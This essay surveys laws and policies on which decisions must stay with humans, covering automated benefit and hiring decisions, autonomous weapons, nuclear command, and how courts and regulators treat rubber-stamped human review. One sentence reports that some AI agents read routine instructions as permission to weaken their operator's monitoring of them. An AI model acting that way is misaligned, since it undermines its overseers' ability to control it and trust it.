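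But a decision that involves no discretion can still be devastating. If a statute ends a housing benefit as soon as a family's income exceeds a fixed limit, a computer could stop the payment over a single euro. Even when the rule is rigid, the facts may be disputed. A benefit can depend on whether two people live as a couple, which no database can establish. German law partly addresses this by requiring authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. On an electronic tax return, for instance, a taxpayer can get an official involved by filling in a free-text field.

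The line also gives governments an incentive to rewrite the law. An authority can't automate hardship payments while the law requires officials to judge who is in hardship. If the legislature replaces that judgment with a points table, the authority can automate the payments, but officials lose the chance to notice a need the table doesn't mention. The rule also requires people to make trivial choices, such as whether to waive a five-euro fee, because those involve discretion too.

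On 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a new law that allowed public authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators had objected that officials would be giving up their powers to algorithms that set their own rules. The Council reasoned that the authorities had not abandoned their powers, because the algorithms would apply only rules and criteria that the authorities had defined in advance.

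Under the ruling, however, the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The law also prohibits using sensitive data in these decisions and requires a human to decide any administrative appeal.

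The limit clearly excludes a benefits system that adjusts its own criteria every night based on the day's claims. How it applies to an agent built on a language model is less clear. Developers can freeze the model so that it doesn't change in use, and the authority can approve each new version, so strictly speaking the agent doesn't revise its own rules. But nobody wrote rules for it to apply, and its developers can't fully explain why it weighed one family's circumstances as it did. The duty to explain would probably be a greater obstacle than the ban on self-revision.

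### Drawing the line by impact

Canada's federal directive sorts whole systems into the four impact levels described earlier. At Levels I and II, a department may let the system decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and a human must make the final decision. The directive doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals, or between fixed rules and discretion.

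This design mainly serves the reasons for requiring human decisions that depend on how good the machine is. The assessment adds points for whatever makes errors more harmful or more likely. If a department scores at least 80% of the available points for precautions such as testing and consultation, the tool takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system at 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II and no longer require a human decision. That is reasonable if the precautions prevent mistakes, but testing a machine doesn't give people an official who can answer for a refusal.

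The directive assigns one level to a whole system, so it can miss a grave case in a mostly harmless programme. Suppose a department automates visitor visa decisions, and the system is rated Level II because most refusals only postpone a holiday. For an applicant whose mother is dying in Toronto, a refusal can never be put right, yet no officer has to read the application. Conversely, an official must make every final decision in a Level III programme, including thousands of straightforward approvals that California or Scotland would leave to a computer.

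The four tests give different answers on the same facts. The table shows the result of each test as if it governed every public and private decision-maker.

| Decision | Courts (France) | Bad news (California) | Discretion (Germany) | Impact (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing an offender | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Ending a benefit because income is one euro over a fixed limit | Not reserved | Reserved | Not reserved | Depends on the system's score |
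| Granting a gun licence where the official has latitude | Not reserved | Not reserved | Reserved | Probably reserved |
| Allocating a donor liver by a fixed points formula | Not reserved | Unclear, as one patient's gain is another's loss | Not reserved | Probably reserved |
| Waiving a five-euro fee at an official's discretion | Not reserved | Not reserved | Reserved | Not reserved |

Lawmakers can combine the tests. A rule that reserved both refusals and discretionary decisions for people would cover the decision to end a family's benefit over one euro as well as the decision to grant a gun licence. But a computer could still grant the licence if the legislature reduced the assessment of character to a checklist. To reserve that decision too, lawmakers would need to add an impact test that counts harm to people other than the applicant.

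## Decisions to use force

The laws on benefits, loans and recruitment mostly don't apply to the armed forces, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems altogether. Yet killing is the decision that governments most widely say they won't leave to a machine. In 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It isn't binding, and "as a rule" allows exceptions that it doesn't list. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

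Nearly every reason for requiring a human decision applies to killing. It is irreversible, and the victim never agreed to let a machine decide and cannot appeal. The arguments from accountability and dignity also apply, because the killing is deliberate.

In war, a person usually has to judge a particular attack rather than each individual it might kill. Soldiers have always killed people whom nobody judged individually. An artillery officer who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. The laws of war require a judgment about whether the trench holds enemy fighters who haven't surrendered, and whether the harm to civilians nearby would be excessive compared with the military gain. No formula sets how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a radar station. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a lawful attack can still be a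 mistake, because it may split a coalition or turn a local community against the troops who depend on it. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

### How far states agree

States negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts agreed on what the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the basic elements for defining such weapons and their use. These include a requirement for control and human judgment.

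The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It also matters who picks the targets. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it works out which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. This is close to the distinction between judging a case and choosing a rule for a class of cases.

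States disagree about what the requirement for human control means. Turkey stated that it creates no new legal standard and doesn't demand constant, direct control. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important for obeying the laws of war but said that each state should choose the form of that control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

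In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that a draft from July contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, since soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender.

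In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the agreed elements. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons. Others reply, as In den Bosch told ThePrint in March, that existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

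No major power in these talks defends weapons without any human control, but these powers disagree about how much control is enough and whether anyone else may hold them to that standard.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. The Arms Control Association notes that neither version explains what "appropriate" means. The directive's definitions were still under debate in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

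The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that choose their own targets, though it is often mistaken for a ban on them. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before troops receive the weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. A commander could therefore exercise the judgment the directive requires by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon, as with the sentry gun, without anyone judging each attack.

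Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main group is operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle themselves. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, so a gun that selected people as targets would not qualify.

The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber operations or mines, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it doesn't bind the CIA, police or border forces. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which probably include software that only draws up a list of targets for people to approve, even if that list determines who is killed.

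### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been most explicit about human control over nuclear weapons. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, and both governments published the statement.

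The American commitment is wider because it covers the information that reaches the president. In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. If an AI system had combined the sensor readings and sent the Soviet leadership a warning that an attack was under way, with ten minutes to respond, a human would still have controlled the decision to launch, as the Lima statement requires. But no officer would have assessed the warning before it reached the leadership.

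Neither commitment is a treaty or includes inspections. A new administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress. A statute is harder to drop, and Congress stated in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that human beings take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. China has made no comparable public promise about its warning systems.

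### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013. It started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that kind of button-pressing. The phrase didn't specify how much understanding is enough, which helps explain why so many states could support it.

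The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

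Neither condition mentions approving each attack. A system could pass both with nobody watching it, or fail both while an operator confirms every shot.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery with human operators at the controls shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's commanders wanted to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the system failed to distinguish between the two, so the tracking condition was not met. Under the tracing condition, responsibility lies with whoever set the criteria and designed the training rather than with the operators,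 who didn't understand how easily the system could make this mistake. By contrast, a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the open sea, with no other aircraft or ships nearby, might satisfy both conditions even though no person assesses the incoming missile.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, for example, homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. Tracing is satisfied if the officer who launches the drone has studied it and knows what it may do. Tracking depends on where the drone flies. A radar signal is nearly all the officer needs it to detect over an empty desert, but over a town the officer also has reason to care about civilians near the radar, whom the drone can't detect from the signal.

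The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would make it easier to track whether a target is still military, because a tank remains a military target between launch and impact. By contrast, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers, so it may stop being a military target before the weapon hits it.

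With an AI-generated target list, a person approves each entry before anyone fires. But if the software lists a building as a barracks because of a five-year-old record, and the army has since moved out, tracking fails because the list doesn't reflect the change. A reviewer can restore tracking by checking a recent photograph, but not by rereading the same record. Tracing can also fail, because the engineer may understand the software but not the target, the analyst may know the area but not how the software ranks targets, and the commander who signs may understand neither.

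Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account helps identify where control broke down and explains why giving a person a button to press isn't enough. But a commander may understand a weapon well and accept responsibility for it without considering whether a particular attack should happen. Anyone who thinks a person should make that judgment must add it as a separate condition.

### A thousand targets in a day

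Software that helps produce target lists played a large part in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Summers, the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir and running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said a human makes the final decision.

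More than 1,000 targets in a day averages out to less than 86.4 seconds per target, but this doesn't show how long people spent deciding on each strike. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Planners may also have chosen many fixed targets, such as airfields, months before the war. The time spent may have varied too, from seconds for an isolated missile site to several hours for a building in a city.

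At 20 minutes a target, a proper review of 1,000 targets would have taken 333 hours, or about 14 teams working around the clock that day. If a single commander had to approve every strike, that person would have had at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. To determine whether people really judged these attacks, investigators would need to know how many reviewers there were, when they looked at each target, what they could see and how many targets they rejected.

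Summers argues that Western militaries can't keep their present standard of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight by agreeing now on which judgments to reserve for humans, and by using the same technology to improve the quality of oversight. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

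One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

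Each of the suggested causes would call for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer with the same file might also have approved the strike, and only newer information would have saved the school. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, a person had the right information but lacked the authority or time to stop the attack. If people relied too much on AI, reviewers accepted an entry they could have found to be wrong. All three could be true. Minab counts against treating a formal human decision as proof of control, because on Amodei's account a human made the final decision here too. It is not good evidence that a machine chose the school until investigators publish what happened.

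### Who sets the limit

Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over whether a company that supplies AI may restrict its military use. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

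The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

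A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a contractual limit on the model's use stays in force if Pentagon policy changes. But Anthropic is unelected, and a company that can restrict a weapon could also change its terms during a war. The Pentagon answers to elected leaders, but it wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. A statute would avoid both problems because neither the company nor the Pentagon could drop it alone. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though its approval is not enough to make them law.

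### The military case for more autonomy

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new combatant command for autonomous warfare, the military's twelfth (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

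One argument for autonomy is that it could spare civilians. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how drone pilots suffer fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. Machines don't tire, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could also hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't need to protect itself. Russia told the UN talks that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of war.

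A remotely controlled robot can also hold its fire, though, since its operator is miles away and just as safe. Precision requires both choosing the right point to aim at and hitting it, and people often confuse the two. A weapon may hit within a metre of its aim point and still kill the wrong people if whoever or whatever chose that point was mistaken about who was there. Better guidance doesn't require a machine to choose the target, as in the case of the air-to-air missile in the first section. If machines became better at telling fighters from civilians, the case for letting them choose targets would be much stronger, but an army would have to demonstrate that ability against enemies who disguise themselves and hide among civilians.

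The need for speed is a stronger argument for delegating decisions to machines in some situations than in others. When 30 missiles are heading for a ship, waiting for a person to judge each one could sink it. Summers accepts air defence as the closest precedent for AI targeting, but notes that it works in a narrow range of situations and within limits that people set in advance. An ammunition depot doesn't move, so an hour's review does little harm. A mobile missile launcher is a harder case because it may fire and drive away within minutes. The commander has to weigh the risk that its next missile will kill people against the chance that the vehicle is a civilian lorry.

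Speed also creates a risk for both sides. If two countries each let machines respond to the other's movements, a mistaken shot could start an exchange of fire before either government knew the shot had been fired. By delegating their own attacks, the two governments would together have delegated the decision to escalate.

Lost communications are the most difficult case for requiring a person to approve every attack. If an operator must confirm each strike, an enemy can disable a drone by jamming its link to the operator. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended. A jammed drone can't request instructions, so it has to stop, and the soldiers it was supposed to protect may die as a result.

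An officer can avoid much of this disadvantage by choosing the target before the link fails. If the officer has identified a particular gun and the drone steers itself over the last kilometre, a person has judged the attack and jamming doesn't prevent the drone from completing it. The gun may move or civilians may arrive, but over a minute or two that risk is similar to the risk an artillery officer takes when firing a shell. The risk is much greater if the officer releases 500 drones to search a district for anything that looks like a gun, because nobody has judged any of the individual attacks.

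## The letter and the intent of an oversight rule

Suppose an army requires a human to approve every attack. An officer who releases 500 drones over a district could press "approve" whenever a drone reports a gun, without looking at the pictures. This would follow the letter of the rule, since its words require only an approval before each attack. It would not meet the rule's intent, which was presumably for someone to judge whether each target was a gun and who was standing near it.

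Courts and data protection regulators have dealt with the same problem in rules about people's jobs and money, where organisations have good reason to keep a person in the process but little reason to pay for that person's time.

### Four ways to follow or break a rule

An employer can satisfy both the letter and the intent of a rule that a person must approve every job rejection before it takes effect. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a study of recruitment by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives an example. Software ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter then goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also look at CVs, and decides whether each candidate progresses.

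If the same recruiter instead ticks the 300 lowest-ranked names and clicks "reject" without judging any of them, the employer has met the letter of the rule, because a person approved every rejection, but has defeated its intent. Approving a machine's output without judging it is called rubber-stamping.

An employer can also break the letter of a rule while serving its intent. Suppose the rule requires the recruiter to record each approval in the software before the email goes out, and the software crashes on a Friday. She reads a candidate's answers, decides to reject him, asks a colleague to send the email and records the approval on Monday. An auditor would find a breach, but the recruiter still judged the candidate's answers herself, which is the purpose of the rule.

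Uber broke both the letter and the intent of the oversight rule, according to the Dutch data protection authority. In August 2026 the authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and for permanently deactivating those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. As of October, no court had given a final ruling.

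### When a rule uses up the attention it needs

Following an oversight rule to the letter can defeat its intent. Suppose a benefits agency orders its officials to approve every step that an AI agent takes, including opening a document or redoing a sum. If the agent takes 40 steps on each claim and an official handles 30 claims a day, the official must give 1,200 approvals, which take five hours at 15 seconds each. In an eight-hour day, that leaves three hours to decide whether 30 families get paid, or six minutes per family instead of the 16 available without the step-by-step approvals.

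The official's attention probably suffers more than the timetable. After 39 requests to approve something harmless, the refusal appears in the same kind of box. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators who rarely see a failure become less vigilant over time. When a controller misses a critical alert, the paper recommends asking both why the controller failed to act and why the system sent so many alerts.

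The agency could let the agent open documents without approval and still require human approval for deadlines, closures and refusals. This would serve the rule's intent much better, but it would break the letter of the rule until someone amends it. The agency would still have to judge whether a step is harmless by its consequences, as with the archive that clears itself after 30 days.

### How courts and regulators read for intent

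Article 22 of the GDPR bans certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that reads "solely" literally might conclude that one click by an employee takes a decision outside the ban.

European data protection authorities rejected this reading in joint guidelines last revised in 2018. As AEPD quotes them, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Even if an employee handles the file, the decision is still solely automated under the guidelines when that employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

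The EU's top court, the CJEU, went further in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, and OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Under the letter of the rule, the agency could correctly say that it had decided nothing, since it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

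The court looked at the effect of a low score, which led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, even if bank employees took part.

Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* describes the part of the court's reasoning that concerned explanations. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank generally couldn't explain the score either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Both organisations could then comply with the law without explaining the score to the applicant.

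The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of low scorers presumably qualifies, but one that refuses 60% may not. The agency also doesn't control how its customers use the score, so the same score could count as a decision when sent to one bank and only as information when sent to another.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence of whether a clerk is exercising judgment. If a score is right 95% of the time, a perfectly careful clerk will follow it 95% of the time. Courts and regulators have expected the organisation to supply other evidence that the clerk was exercising judgment.

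The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took that approach in April 2023, when it ruled for the Uber drivers whose case came up earlier. Uber said that members of its Risk team in Cracow had manually investigated every signal of possible fraud. The drivers had no personal contact with anyone at Uber, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. The court found no case in which the team had talked to a driver after the first temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted the reviews, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

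The Dutch regulator raised a similar problem with the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, which uses automated tools to select cases. According to the Belastingdienst's response, one of the regulator's concerns was that people did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or that the authority could not yet show that they did.

An agent under human oversight can also defeat an instruction's intent. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. The same month, the British regulator warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI systems act autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

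### The British test

British law now contains its own version of the anti-fabrication principle. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO asks whether a human can really influence the decision before the organisation applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet the test.

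The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds that reviewers should understand the system's logic and limitations and take account of the data behind the decision. They should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because designers finish their work before anyone uses the system on a particular person.

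An example in the guidance shows that the test can be easy to pass. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, even though the machine collected all the evidence.

### The candidates marked red

The ICO published its recruitment study and the draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The employers in the study used software that gives each applicant a "fit" score based on written applications, skills tests and similar material. Recruiters set the weights for traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness.

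Most of these employers thought they were using the software to support decisions, not to make them. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores and choose by hand who went on to the next stage. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

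The ICO's case study describes a manager who can see all of each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. She was trained to review every score. She starts with the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated.

So within a single recruitment process, only some applicants got human judgment. With 500 applicants, the manager might spend ten minutes on each of 50 green candidates and three seconds on each of 300 red ones, for a total of more than eight hours on the green applications and 15 minutes on the red ones. She could truthfully say that she had spent the whole day reviewing applications, even though most of the people she rejected would have had no review.

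This pattern also hides the software's worst mistakes from the person who is supposed to catch them. The manager finds out that the software marked a weak candidate green when she reads the answers, but she never finds out that it marked a strong candidate red. She may come to think that the software, if anything, rates candidates too highly.

British law would have let the employers automate most rejections openly if they provided the Article 22C safeguards, such as human review on request. But they believed they had only decision support, and an employer who thinks a manager made the decision sees no need to offer those safeguards. The red candidates therefore had less protection than if the employers had admitted that no human was involved. The ICO now expects employers either to provide the safeguards or to ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate. It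 also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, which reported that 37% automated rejections entirely.

The study doesn't establish how common glancing is across British employers, and a glance is sometimes enough. If a driving job requires a licence and the applicant doesn't have one, the reviewer needs only three seconds. When software automatically applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the draft guidance treats the result as the human's decision. A fit score is different because the software evaluates the person.

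### Claim reviews at Cigna

A similar defence was central to an earlier American case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked the treatment on each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the treatment and diagnosis didn't match, a doctor signed the denial.

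At that rate, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Some reviews may have taken longer than the average, but few could have been careful. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on a tenth of the claims and none on the rest, they would still have had only 12 seconds for each claim they reviewed, barely enough time to open a patient's records.

Cigna disputed the report. It said the software only matched codes for common, relatively cheap procedures, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they came after treatment. If matching codes is enough to decide whether the insurer should pay, a doctor would add little by looking for longer, but the doctor's signature also adds nothing and shouldn't reassure a patient who receives the bill. If a patient's history could change the decision, 1.2 seconds was too short for a doctor to check it.

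Patients sued in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had been lawful.

### What a reviewer needs

Official guidance lists what must be in place for a person's involvement to be meaningful. The EDPS paper adopts four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a longer list in March 2025 in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It announced its final guidance that July under the same headings of people, technology, process and governance (*Better decision-making with AI* (2025)). Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, including staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it.

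| Condition | EDPS's four conditions | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | AI Act, Article 14(4) | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reject the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seeing an error and being unable to correct it |
| Can understand and evaluate the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misreading a score, or deferring to it because it looks expert |
| Can consider facts the machine didn't use | No | Yes | No | Checking the machine's answer against its own faulty data |
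| Knows that people over-trust machines | No | Yes | Yes | Automation bias |
| Reviews before the decision takes effect | No | Yes | No | Approving harm that has already happened |
| Has enough time for each case | No | Yes | No | Signing files unread |
| Can disagree without suffering for it | Yes | Yes | No | Agreeing with the machine for self-protection |
| Tries to protect the people affected | Yes | Yes | No | Reviewing to meet a target |
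| Has work that doesn't become routine | No | Yes | No | Fading attention |
| Works for an organisation that tests its reviews | No | Yes | No | Reviews that stop working without anyone noticing |

The AI Act's column has gaps partly because Article 14 is a rule about design, covering what an overseer can see and do on the screen. An employer could buy a system that complies and still give managers three seconds per candidate. Article 26 does bind the employer, but it doesn't mention time. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Act presumes people have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene.

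Time is the simplest condition to check. AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute.

Authority is harder to check because it can exist only on paper. In one example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager sees at once that an automated alert about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever told the manager how to change anything in the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups to determine how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told staff that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Advisers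 never had to justify accepting the algorithm's result, so accepting it was the safest choice.

Reviewers can have the power and knowledge they need and still fail to protect people. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. The EDPS notes that staff could in theory have understood and stopped incorrect notices, but management wanted volume. Many employees processed notices without a proper review, a problem that more training on the software would not have fixed.

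The Dutch condition about outside facts addresses a different weakness, which is that the data behind a score can mislead. A misplaced comma can make a payment look large enough to suggest fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can discover this by phoning the person or opening another record, but not from a risk score alone. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that showing the score in red may itself suggest guilt. A red score could similarly bias a reviewer against a job applicant.

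The Dutch guidance suggests testing whether reviewers are judging outputs through what it calls mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately inserts misleading data or wrong outputs. A reviewer who approves 95% of ordinary outputs may be careful or careless, but one who approves 20 out of 20 planted errors isn't judging them. The guidance also suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm didn't select, and having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer.

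### The intent depends on the reason for the rule

None of these conditions settles what the reviewer should achieve. Schwemer and Koivisto ask whether human involvement should be judged by decision quality and error rates or is "about something else entirely". The answer determines whether an arrangement that breaks the letter of a rule still serves its intent.

Suppose the law requires an official to approve every benefit refusal. An agency's AI system proposes 10,000 refusals a year, of which 400 are wrong. Officials catch half of the wrong ones, so 200 families wrongly go without benefits. The agency then replaces the officials with a second AI system from another developer, which catches 320 of the errors and misses 80. If neither check blocks any correct refusals, and the rule exists only to prevent mistakes, the agency has broken the letter of the rule but served its intent better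 than the officials did. This improvement depends on the two systems having different weaknesses. If both misread the same kind of payslip, the second will approve the first one's errors.

If the rule exists so that someone can answer for each refusal, the second machine contributes nothing. A family that asks who decided to stop its payments gets no better answer from two machines, or ten, than from one. This applies equally to the 9,600 families whom the agency rightly refused and to those it wrongly refused. The second machine doesn't meet the argument from dignity either, because no person has considered the family's case. If Parliament authorised the second machine, that would remove only the basic objection from legitimacy.

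Conversely, an official might read every file, weigh it conscientiously and catch none of the 400 errors. That official would satisfy a rule about accountability but be useless under one about accuracy, so we can't judge whether this oversight works without knowing which rule applies.

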